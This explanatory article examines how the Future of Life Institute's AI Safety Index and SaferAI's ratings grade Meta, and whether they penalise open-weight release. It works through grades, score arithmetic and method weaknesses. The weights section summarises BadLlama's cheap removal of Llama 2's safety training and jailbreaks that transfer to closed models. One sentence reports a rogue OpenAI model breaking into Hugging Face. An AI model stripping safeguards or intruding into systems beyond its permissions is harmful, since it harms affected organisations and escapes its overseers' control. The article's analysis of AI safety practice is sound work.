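# How AI Safety Scorecards Grade Meta, and Whether They Penalize Open Release

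## What is an AI safety scorecard, and what does releasing a model's weights change?

An AI safety scorecard compares and grades AI companies on their safety practices, documents or models. Outside organisations compile scorecards, mostly from public material, and publish the results as letter grades, percentages or rankings. Taking part is voluntary, and a bad grade has no legal consequence. Scorecards grade the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several Chinese firms and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta has mostly scored low, though it came fourth of nine in the July 2026 edition of the best-known scorecard.

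Many of these companies' safety promises are still voluntary, and few outsiders have time to read all their policies. A scorecard compares them for journalists, legislators and investors. Its compilers also hope a public ranking will push companies to improve. Max Tegmark, who chairs the organisation behind the best-known scorecard, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that its survey of companies was already affecting their internal discussions.

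That organisation is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that has campaigned on catastrophic risks from technology since 2014. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. FLI has published its AI Safety Index since 2024. A panel of outside experts sets the grades, but Axios pointed out that several panel members share serious concerns about advanced AI. That is a reason to check how the panel arrives at its grades, though it doesn't make them wrong.

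SaferAI is a smaller French non-profit that works on AI risk management, including technical standards. Its ratings are narrower than FLI's Index. It gives each company a percentage score for how well the company's approach to risk management would identify, measure and limit severe risks.

### Documents, conduct and models

A grader can look at what a company has written, what it has done, or how its models behave. A company may do well on one of these and badly on another.

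The most important document is usually the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. A grader can check whether the framework's danger thresholds are measurable, who has the power to stop a release, and whether anyone outside the company audits the process. Such documents are easy to compare, but they state intentions, and companies revise them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to specified limits.

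Conduct includes whether the company tested a model before releasing it, let outsiders test it too, and kept its promises. It is harder to grade because much of it isn't public. It can also differ from a company's written policies. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but found that Meta undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company.

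Testers grade a model's behaviour by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions, and counting, for instance, how often it helps with a dangerous request. The results are direct evidence about the model, but only about the version and configuration tested. They can also differ from what a company's safety documents would suggest. Alibaba Cloud had no published safety framework in July 2026, yet its models did better on the benchmarks than the reviewers had expected.

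Open release affects each of these differently. The decision to publish a model's weights is conduct. It needn't affect the documents, since a company can write an equally thorough framework for a model whose weights it plans to publish. The effect on measured model behaviour depends largely on whether testers run the model alone or the developer's service with extra filters.

### Weights, and open and closed models

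A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a relatively short program that combines them with the user's text to compute a reply. During training, a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the model's output moves closer to what the developer wants. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can run or alter the model without repeating the expensive training that produced it.

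An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence says. A closed model can be used only through a service run by its developer or a partner, either in an app or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Hosting companies also offer open-weight models as a service, so customers may use both kinds through similar chat windows, but nobody has to go through the developer to use an open-weight model.

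Companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", using the term more loosely than is usual in software. The weights alone don't reveal the training data or code, and a licence may restrict how people use the weights. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, required companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. Someone collects examples of the behaviour they want, trains the model on them for a short while, and gets a slightly different set of weights. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but another round of it, on examples of compliance, can remove the refusals.

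### What the developer gives up

*Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), is a useful official account of releasing model weights. Some of its judgements about what models can do are now out of date, but the mechanics of release haven't changed.

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. NTIA regarded such a release as practically irreversible, like that of any other file on the internet. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month after launch, the developer can only publish a better version and ask people to move to it. With a closed model, the developer could switch it off or replace it for every user at once.

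Releasing the weights also limits the developer's ability to monitor use. Requests to a closed model pass through computers that the developer or its partner controls, so staff can look for signs of misuse and block accounts. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the developer doesn't see their requests. NTIA thought such use would be hard to oversee unless the person publicly uploaded the modified model.

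The developer also can no longer enforce its safeguards. Some of these sit outside the model, such as software that screens requests and answers, and anyone running the weights themselves can leave that software out. Others are refusals trained into the model, which fine-tuning can remove. NTIA cited a 2023 experiment, *BadLlama*, in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while keeping the model's general performance.

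Users can also get around a closed model's safeguards. They can "jailbreak" it by wording a request so that the model fails to refuse, or fine-tune it through the API, which some developers allow. But a developer that controls access can screen the data customers send or mix safety examples into their fine-tuning. NTIA found that neither measure works reliably once the weights are public. Developers who release weights therefore have to build in protection beforehand. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive fine-tuning by someone who holds the weights, and one approach is to weaken the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects. In 2024 NTIA thought the evidence on how well different safeguards work was still limited.

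### What outsiders gain

The most practical benefit is private hosting. A company with sensitive data can run an open-weight model on its own computers and never send that data to an AI developer. Private hosting also lets users avoid the developer's rules on use, which could help criminals but sometimes helps their victims too. In 2026, a rogue OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. Hugging Face said it had defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

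Releasing weights also makes independent study easier. Universities and non-profits that cannot afford to train a large model can examine an existing one, for instance to work out how its internal computations produce an answer. NTIA cited Llama 2, which enabled outside research on training models from human feedback, a method that OpenAI had introduced. Auditors can check a developer's safety tests themselves. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing of a model, but insufficient for the most exhaustive kind. Attackers can also learn from this access. One method for jailbreaking Llama 2 also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, both closed models.

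Users can also adapt an open-weight model, by compressing it so that it costs less to run or by fine-tuning it for a narrow job. Some adaptations make a model safer. In one of NTIA's examples, the maker of an online therapy chatbot adds filters for harmful mental-health content that the developer of a general-purpose model might not have thought of.

### Meta's releases, 2023 to 2026

For about three years, Meta was the most prominent large US company releasing its models' weights openly. It offered the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within days. Meta released Llama 2's weights for public download that July, followed by Llama 3's in April 2024 and Llama 4's in April 2025.

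On 8 April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, a closed model and the first from its new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described it as a pivot from the company's open-source strategy. Muse Spark ran Meta's own assistant, but at first only a few selected partners could use it through an API, in a private preview. Fortune (2026) considered it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals because of this limited access. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

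It began to do so on 10 August 2026, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) and can run on a personal computer with a single graphics card. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay the same day warning against control of advanced AI by a select few. ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) that the licence was permissive and that Zuckerberg also promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. But when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it would not say whether it would open the weights, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

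On October 12, Meta introduced its most capable models so far, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. It offered the first through its API and its coding tool, Muse Code, and the second to Muse Code subscribers, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). On October 15, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time, along with tools for fine-tuning it. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows that this was the promised Muse Spark 1.2 under another name.

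Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise considerations of their own, and that the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. The licence sets limited commercial terms and lets many developers use the model for free. It runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so a model of this size no longer needs a data centre.

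Meta's October release of Muse Spark Open looks like a partial change of direction, though Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treated it as a reversal. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable US open-weight model three days after announcing the stronger Muse Wonder, which can only be right if Muse Wonder's weights are not public. Meta also released its next model, the small and cheap Muse Ember, on its API on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). So by early December 2026, Meta was again publishing the weights of some models while keeping its flagship, its most capable released model, closed.

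FLI stopped collecting evidence for its July 2026 Index on 3 June, after Meta had released the closed Muse Spark but before it released Muse Glimmer or Muse Spark Open. Reviewers were therefore grading Meta when its flagship was closed, though it had released open-weight Llama models for several years. Meta's flagship was still open when earlier editions graded the company.

Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models that came last in July, told Axios that the Index's approach penalizes open-source efforts like its own. If Mistral is right, that penalty might also explain much of Meta's record. Meta chose to publish its weights, and a grader might fairly count that choice. But whether or not a company publishes weights, it can test its models thoroughly, set measurable limits and protect employees who raise concerns, or neglect to do so. Do Meta's low grades reflect its conduct on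 those matters, or its decision to publish the weights?

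## What grades has the AI Safety Index given Meta, and how are they produced?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published four editions of the AI Safety Index, and Meta's overall grade has risen from an F in the first to a D+ in the latest. That is still low, but FLI's reviewers mark strictly, and no company has received an overall grade above C+ in any edition. The table compares Meta's grades in the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) with those in the three editions since.

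| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall grade | F | D | D | D+ |
| Overall score | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Rank | 6th of 6 | 5th of 7 | 6th of 8 | 4th of 9 |
| Risk assessment | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D- | D- | D | D+ |
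| Information sharing | F | D | D- | D+ |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Number of reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Did Meta answer the survey? | No, only pointed to public material | No | No | Yes |

Risk assessment covers whether a company tests its flagship model for dangerous abilities. Current harms covers mainly benchmark results and safeguards, and safety frameworks covers published policies. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people. Governance and accountability covers company structure and whistleblower protection. Information sharing covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and, in every edition except July 2025, lobbying.

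Meta's current grade is still the D+ it received in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's home page lists that edition among its recent projects, and no later one. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the last winter edition on 2 December 2025, so a new one may be close.

Meta's rise from sixth place in December 2025 to fourth in July 2026 was smaller than it looks. In December, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, and Meta was 0.07 behind xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in fourth. Meta's score then rose by 0.22, while the scores of the other seven companies in both editions fell, xAI's by 0.52. Meta would have come fourth even if its own score had stayed the same. Its position looks fairly secure, at 0.44 points ahead of the next company and 0.69 behind Google DeepMind in third.

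### From evidence to letter grades

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first choose the indicators, each a single item of evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. In July 2025, FLI said it looked for indicators that showed real differences between companies and had enough public evidence. It also preferred actions companies had taken to promises they had made. The July 2026 edition has four to ten indicators in each domain.

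Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also choose the companies, mainly by how capable their models are. They consult Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Meta no longer had a frontier model when FLI chose companies for the December 2025 edition, but FLI kept it in for one more edition because Meta was still investing in research aimed at superintelligence.

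Next, staff collect public evidence on each company: the technical documents that come with its models, research papers, policies, executives' testimony, news reports and benchmark results. Some of it comes from other organisations. For the safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses indicators developed by SaferAI, which also shared the evidence behind its own ratings. FLI's reviewers do all the scoring, but if both organisations give a company's framework a low mark, the two findings are not fully independent.

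Staff also send each company a survey about matters companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing policies, internal use of new models and arrangements with outside testers. The latest survey had 35 questions. Meta didn't return either 2025 survey but answered the 2026 one, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai, a Chinese developer listed as Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

All this goes into grading sheets, one for each domain. Each sheet defines its indicators, explains why they matter and lists what staff found about each company. FLI publishes the sheets with the report, so outsiders can check the evidence that reviewers received.

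The reviewers are academics and people from non-profits, and the Future of Life Institute describes them as volunteers. A reviewer reads the sheet for a domain, decides how much each indicator should count, and gives each company one letter grade for the whole domain. Reviewers can add short reasons and recommendations. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute told them they could also use their own knowledge from outside the sheets. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and they mostly take the ones they know best.

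FLI gives reviewers a description of each grade to keep standards consistent. In the 2024 scale for risk assessment, an A required a detailed understanding of all the risks from the company's systems, with outside verification. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, a D meant that the company's assessments were insufficient to gauge the level of risk, and an F meant that the company had not seriously engaged with the task. FLI asks reviewers to grade against these descriptions and not against other companies, which helps explain why even the leaders get Cs. However, the 2024 grading sheets also used colours to mark the best and worst performers on some indicators, which could have encouraged reviewers to compare companies.

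### From letters to an overall score

FLI converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale. An A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3. FLI then averages these numbers to get a company's score in each domain. In July 2025, Meta scored 0.33 for existential safety, which two Fs and a D would produce.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. For Meta in July 2025 the calculation was:

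(1.00 + 1.65 + 1.50 + 0.33 + 0.85 + 1.00) ÷ 6 = 1.055

The Future of Life Institute published this as 1.06. It rounds down when converting a score back into a letter, so Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 in December 2025 got a D- because a D starts at 1.0. Meta's current score of 1.32 is just above the 1.3 needed for a D+.

The 2024 figures fit the rule slightly less well. Meta's domain scores of 1.50, 1.18, 0.35, 0.17, 0.80 and 0 average 0.67, but the Future of Life Institute published an overall score of 0.65. Zhipu AI's overall score is also slightly below its average, while the other four companies' scores match. The discrepancy is too small to change Meta's letter grade or rank.

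In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute described the same averaging rule, and Meta's grades are consistent with it. The same was true in July 2026, when the institute gave only letters for the domains. Meta's six letters that month allow an average from 1.05 to just under 1.47, and its score of 1.32 is within that range.

FLI averages the six domains equally, so going up a full letter in existential safety, which has four indicators, adds as much to a company's average as doing so in information sharing, which has ten (about 0.17 points). Meta has had an F for existential safety every time, which has lowered its average. In July 2026, six of the nine companies, including Meta, failed that domain, and the best grade was a D+. Max Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that reviewers had found it "kind of jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

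In December 2025, FLI required at least three grades for each domain. If only three reviewers graded a domain, one of them could have lifted Meta from sixth place to fifth by raising its grade there a full letter, which would have added 0.06 to its overall score.

### How far the editions can be compared

The first edition is the hardest to compare with the others. Its 42 indicators included companies' mission statements, boards and carbon offsets, all of which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dropped as separate indicators when it cut the list to 33 for the July 2025 edition. The first edition also treated its 85-question survey differently, taking one grade step off the transparency score of any company that didn't take part. Meta only pointed FLI to material it had already published, which FLI seems to have counted as not taking part.

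The penalty can't have lowered Meta's overall score much, because one grade step in one domain changes that score by only about 0.05. Without the penalty, Meta might barely have reached a D-, but it would still have come last. Since July 2025, reviewers have instead considered survey participation as one of the indicators.

FLI made another late change in 2024, after the reviewers had graded. It had told them it would add a small bonus to the scores of xAI and Zhipu AI, because larger companies with stronger models should meet a higher standard. FLI dropped the bonus for simplicity and said this made no difference to the ranking, though reviewers may have been harder on the two smaller companies because they expected FLI to compensate.

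Meta's score rose by 0.41 between the first and second editions, its biggest improvement so far. Nearly all of the increase came from safety frameworks, where its score rose from 0.35 to 1.50, and information sharing, where it rose from 0 to 1.00. Meta had published a safety framework between editions, so the first gain reflects a real change in the company. The gain in information sharing is harder to interpret because FLI had rewritten most of that domain's indicators and moved lobbying, for which reviewers had criticised Meta, to the governance domain.

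Later changes were smaller, but some probably affected Meta's grades. In the December 2025 edition, FLI moved lobbying from governance back to information sharing. Reviewers had marked Meta down for lobbying against AI safety laws, and after the move its governance grade rose from D- to D while its information sharing grade fell from D to D-. The move probably explains part of both changes, so the letters alone don't show that Meta became better governed or more secretive. The information sharing category also gained three indicators on voluntary commitments, which may have lowered Meta's grade there too.

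In July 2026 FLI added indicators on military use and major safety incidents to the current harms domain. Military use had been an indicator in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's grade in the domain fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer cited its record on children's safety, which no earlier indicator in that domain had covered. The additions probably hurt Meta, but its overall score still rose that month.

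Reviewers' standards may also have shifted. Z.ai has never published a safety framework, but its score for safety frameworks was 0.35 in December 2024, zero in July 2025 and 0.88 in December 2025. Reviewers did have some new evidence for the last score. The Future of Life Institute reported that they gave Z.ai credit for investing in a safety team and for promising to inform regulators in certain cases. Even so, a company's score in this domain can apparently change by most of a letter grade without the company publishing a framework, and some of the changes in Meta's own domain grades were no larger than that.

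Four people have served on the panel for every edition: the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, left after the first edition because he lacked time.

The last two editions are the easiest to compare because they share 35 indicators, and six of the seven reviewers in July 2026 also served on the previous panel. Meta's rise from 1.10 to 1.32 is therefore better evidence of a change at Meta than its larger rise from 0.65 to 1.06, although its decision to answer the survey complicates even that comparison.

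### Weaknesses of the method

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advised readers to treat the Index's results as "one input among many". Its main concern is that the evidence depends on what companies choose to disclose, which makes it difficult to tell whether a company is doing little about safety or just not reporting what it does. FLI also can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It can't assess some important practices at all, such as how much companies spend on protecting their model weights from theft.

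Meta may have lost marks in 2025 because it hadn't published some of what it did. After it answered the survey in 2026, its grades for governance and information sharing both rose to a D+. Disclosure is one of the things FLI wants to encourage, but some of the improvement may mean only that the reviewers knew more about Meta, not that Meta had become safer.

In July 2026, one reviewer thought the Index's "current harms" domain was not fully representative, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) agreed that it probably understates the harm AI systems do. The domain relies largely on benchmarks, which don't capture effects such as the psychological harm a chatbot may do to its users. FLI also thinks the Index may give too little weight to things that are hard to document, such as a company's safety culture.

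The secrecy of the individual grades is a bigger problem for explaining Meta's results. FLI quotes reviewers' comments without names and publishes only the average of their grades. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta's 1.18 for risk assessment in December 2025 came from agreement or a wide split, or how much of a change between editions came from new reviewers. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but FLI could publish the individual grades without names.

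The averages are even harder to interpret because reviewers can weight the indicators as they choose, so two reviewers who agree on every fact about Meta could give it different grades. In July 2025, one reviewer gave extra weight to how companies treat and govern risks, on the sensible grounds that understanding a risk matters little if nobody has the power to act on it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this tension between expert judgement and consistency. Fixed weights would make the grades easier to reproduce, though someone would still have to choose them.

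FLI picks reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest, and Tegmark invited the first panel himself. FLI concedes that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements, and someone with no ties to any company can still have strong views about the industry. In comments FLI published with the December 2025 edition, Russell wanted companies to prove that they could cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. In a comment FLI published in July 2026, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

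Since December 2025, one indicator in the information sharing domain has recorded whether each company endorsed FLI's call for a ban on superintelligence. A company could have good reasons for not signing that are unrelated to how openly it shares information. The effect on the grade is probably small, since a reviewer who weighted the domain's ten indicators equally would make this one worth a sixtieth of the overall score. But it's odd to include it in a measure of companies' safety practices, and doing so makes the index easier to criticize.

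A panel worried about catastrophic risks would probably grade every company harshly, which alone wouldn't lower Meta's rank. The panel's views are more likely to hurt Meta on indicators that reward companies for taking those risks as seriously as the reviewers do. In 2024, Meta scored zero for transparency and communication, and according to the Future of Life Institute, its leaders' repeated dismissal of extreme AI risks notably affected that score. Reviewers who thought those risks were remote would have been much less likely to penalize Meta for dismissing them.

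## How does SaferAI rate Meta, and what do its percentages measure?

SaferAI's latest score for Meta is 21%, the fourth highest of twelve companies. SaferAI assesses only one document from each company, its safety framework, using fixed weights, and publishes a reason for every score. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) instead lets its reviewers weight the evidence as they choose and keeps their individual grades secret.

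The percentage measures how fully that document covers a long list of risk management practices, not how dangerous Meta's models are or how much of the danger Meta has under control.

### How SaferAI reaches a percentage

SaferAI takes its standards from older high-risk industries. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, quoted SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, as saying that nuclear power, aviation and biosafety manage risk on very similar principles. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post presenting SaferAI's first ratings, criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for writing safety policies that didn't explicitly refer to this earlier work on risk management. The post said one result was that the policies didn't define how much risk each company would accept.

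Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, set out SaferAI's 65 criteria. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including unexpected ones, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, which warning signs it watches for, and what level of protection each sign requires.
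- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and the checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the practice, and 100% if the framework describes it in an exemplary way. The scores in between are 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

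One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in total, and published more than 100,000 words of explanation. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring still involves judgement, but outsiders can look up why Meta got a particular score and disagree with it.

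The table shows how much each part of the assessment counts and how Meta did.

| Dimension (Meta's score) | Part | Share of overall score | Meta's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification (23%) | Known risks | 10% | 18% |
| | Unknown risks | 5% | 0% |
| | Risk modelling | 10% | 41% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation (27%) | Setting a risk tolerance | 8.75% | 22% |
| | Turning it into thresholds | 16.25% | 29% |
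| Risk treatment (20%) | Safeguards | 12.5% | 15% |
| | Continuous monitoring | 12.5% | 24% |
| Risk governance (15%) | Decision-making | 6.25% | 30% |
| | Advice and challenge | 5% | 21% |
| | Audit | 5% | 5% |
| | Board and other oversight | 5% | 0% |
| | Culture | 2.5% | 3% |
| | Transparency | 1.25% | 33% |

Meta's 21% depends partly on SaferAI's judgements about the text of Meta's framework. One of the criteria on risk tolerance is whether a company says, at least in words, how much risk it will accept in each area. Meta's framework listed outcomes that the company must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. SaferAI commented, "Implicitly, this is a risk tolerance", and gave Meta 75%, the highest score of any company on this criterion. It wanted more detail, such as what would count as widespread damage.

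Two related criteria require numbers. Meta got 10% on one for hoping to encourage research on quantifying risk, which seems generous, and zero on the other because it didn't express its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. The three criteria count equally, so Meta's average was 28%. That average makes up 80% of the score for setting a risk tolerance. The other 20% depends on how the company chose its limit, for instance by consulting the public or regulators. Meta scored zero there, so its risk tolerance score was 22%.

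Setting a tolerance makes up 35% of risk analysis and evaluation. Turning it into thresholds makes up the other 65%, and Meta scored 29% for that:

(0.35 × 22) + (0.65 × 29) = 26.55

SaferAI published this as 27%. The overall score is the average of the four dimensions:

(23 + 27 + 20 + 15) ÷ 4 = 21.25

The criterion on which Meta got 75% is worth about 2.3% of the total, so it contributed 1.75 of Meta's 21 points.

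SaferAI gave Meta 33% for its warning signs, but the scores and weights listed beneath that figure produce 25%. Using 25% would lower Meta's overall score by about 0.4 points, and it would still round to 21%.

### Meta's scores since 2024

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5, with scores above 4 counting as "strong". Chow reported that SaferAI rated both Meta's and Mistral's risk management "very weak". xAI came last with a score of 0, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and Anthropic led with a "moderate" 2.2.

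In July 2025 SaferAI gave Meta 22%, well below Anthropic (35%) and OpenAI (33%) but above Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) noted that Google DeepMind's score had been twice Meta's the year before.

Part of Meta's improvement was real, because it published its first safety framework in February 2025. But SaferAI also changed what it assessed. In 2024 it considered everything the companies published, including research papers and the technical documents that come with models. It then switched to frameworks alone, partly because some companies publish far more than others, which could favour the larger ones. The switch probably helped Meta overtake Google DeepMind, which complained that the 2025 ratings left out some of its safety efforts.

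Stelling and colleagues extended the ratings to twelve companies in a study first published in December 2025 and later revised. In the revised version, Meta scored 21%. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) still led, followed by G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. SaferAI discloses a conflict of interest because it helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and the lowest score was 8%.

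Meta's one-point fall since July and its one-point lead over Google DeepMind are both too small to mean much. Google DeepMind would have gained 1.25 points and passed Meta if its framework had described a board risk committee well enough to score 50% on that criterion.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company whose framework matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They conclude that companies could make much stronger commitments, since their competitors already make them. Even that company would miss nearly half the marks, so Meta's 21% isn't comparable to a score on an exam that most candidates pass. SaferAI deliberately chose an aspirational standard to show how far AI companies are from industries with decades of practice.

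SaferAI's percentages all apply to a framework that Meta has since replaced. On 8 April 2026, Meta published what it called a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). SaferAI does not appear to have scored the new version, which could raise or lower Meta's score.

For example, Stelling and colleagues had criticised Meta for reserving its highest danger level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, because this measures risk against what other tools already make possible. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta instead considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one, which would probably earn a better score. However, in the old framework Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the highest level and couldn't be made safer, while in the corresponding sentence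 of the new one it promises only to apply a list of measures. If SaferAI decided that Meta had given up the promise altogether, Meta would lose about 1.6 points.

The best available evidence on the new framework comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose reviewers raised Meta's safety frameworks grade from D+ to C- in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still criticized the latest frameworks from five companies, including Meta, for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. SaferAI had scored Meta's old framework badly on similar points.

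### Where Meta gained and lost points

Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, which means explaining how a catastrophe might happen. This was the highest score of any company, because Meta's framework described at least one threat scenario for each outcome it wanted to prevent. Meta also had the highest score for setting a risk tolerance, at only 22%. It scored 63% for monitoring new risks after release, while no other company scored more than 25%.

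Meta scored 75% for explaining in its framework how it decides whether to go ahead with a model, as did five other companies. It scored 50% for promising to pause development if its safeguards proved inadequate, and no company scored higher.

Meta scored zero on 25 of the 65 criteria. Seven of those criteria cover outside checks, such as having independent experts review its tests or confirm that its safeguards work. All twelve companies, including Meta, scored zero on the criterion for promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings.

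Meta also lost points for giving no specific justification for excluding nuclear weapons, manipulation or loss of control over AI from its framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It got 10% for security measures, which it described only in general terms, though some of SaferAI's criteria assume that a company will keep control of its model weights.

Governance was Meta's weakest dimension. Its framework didn't make anyone responsible for particular risks and didn't mention an internal audit or a role for the board. Such provisions are among the easier ones to add to a document. Naver, a South Korean internet company that scored only 10% overall, got 90% for board oversight because its framework left final decisions to the board or a risk management committee. The same board oversight score would have added 2.25 points to Meta's total.

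SaferAI's written summary of Meta's strengths and weaknesses is less reliable than its detailed scores, which it sometimes contradicts. In the summary, SaferAI praises Meta for defining its risk thresholds more clearly in numbers than other companies, but it gave Meta zero for numerical thresholds. It calls Meta the only company to monitor risks beyond a model's own abilities, but it gave Google DeepMind 50% for that and Meta 25%. It also places Meta in the bottom three for governance, although three companies scored lower. These statements may be left over from an earlier round of scoring, and they don't affect the 21%.

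### Promises and practice

The main weakness of SaferAI's ratings is that they are based on what a company writes in its framework rather than what it does. A company gets no credit for good practices that its framework leaves out, and it keeps the points for a promise even after breaking it.

For example, SaferAI gave Meta zero for "speak-up culture" because Meta's framework mentioned no whistleblowing procedures. SaferAI's method excludes both Meta's actual whistleblowing policy and the non-disparagement agreement that FLI's reviewers think undermines it. Meta could have gained up to 0.8 points by putting a good policy in its framework while continuing to enforce the agreement.

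Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual technical document. xAI's framework still scored 75% for public reporting of risks. Stelling and colleagues also warn that SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for defining its danger thresholds clearly, even if it set them so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach them.

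SaferAI considers five companies the most advanced, including Meta. Companies outside that group had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, so perhaps the five could learn from them. But smaller developers may find it easier to publish ambitious frameworks because they face less pressure to carry them out, and this may also affect the ranking.

SaferAI's defence is that companies should make these commitments in public. If a framework doesn't mention an important safeguard, regulators and customers can't hold the company to it, however well its staff behave. Written promises are also starting to carry some legal force. California now requires large AI developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation.

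These are good reasons to grade frameworks, but the results are not a ranking of how safely companies behave. For example, Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's narrow lead over Google DeepMind to Meta's more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring, and to Google DeepMind's greater use of phrases such as "if deemed necessary". FLI's Index, which also covers conduct and test results, has always put Google DeepMind ahead.

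### The overlap with the AI Safety Index

SaferAI and FLI both published new ratings on 17 July 2025, and Semafor reported that their findings aligned. On safety frameworks, the two organisations did not reach their views of Meta independently, because FLI's reviewers graded with SaferAI's indicators and evidence.

An evidence sheet that the Future of Life Institute (2025) prepared for the July edition scored five companies on risk identification, using nearly the same criteria, numbering and weights as SaferAI's later study. Meta had 33%, the highest of the five. Reviewers who used the sheet therefore saw percentages very similar to SaferAI's when they chose their grades.

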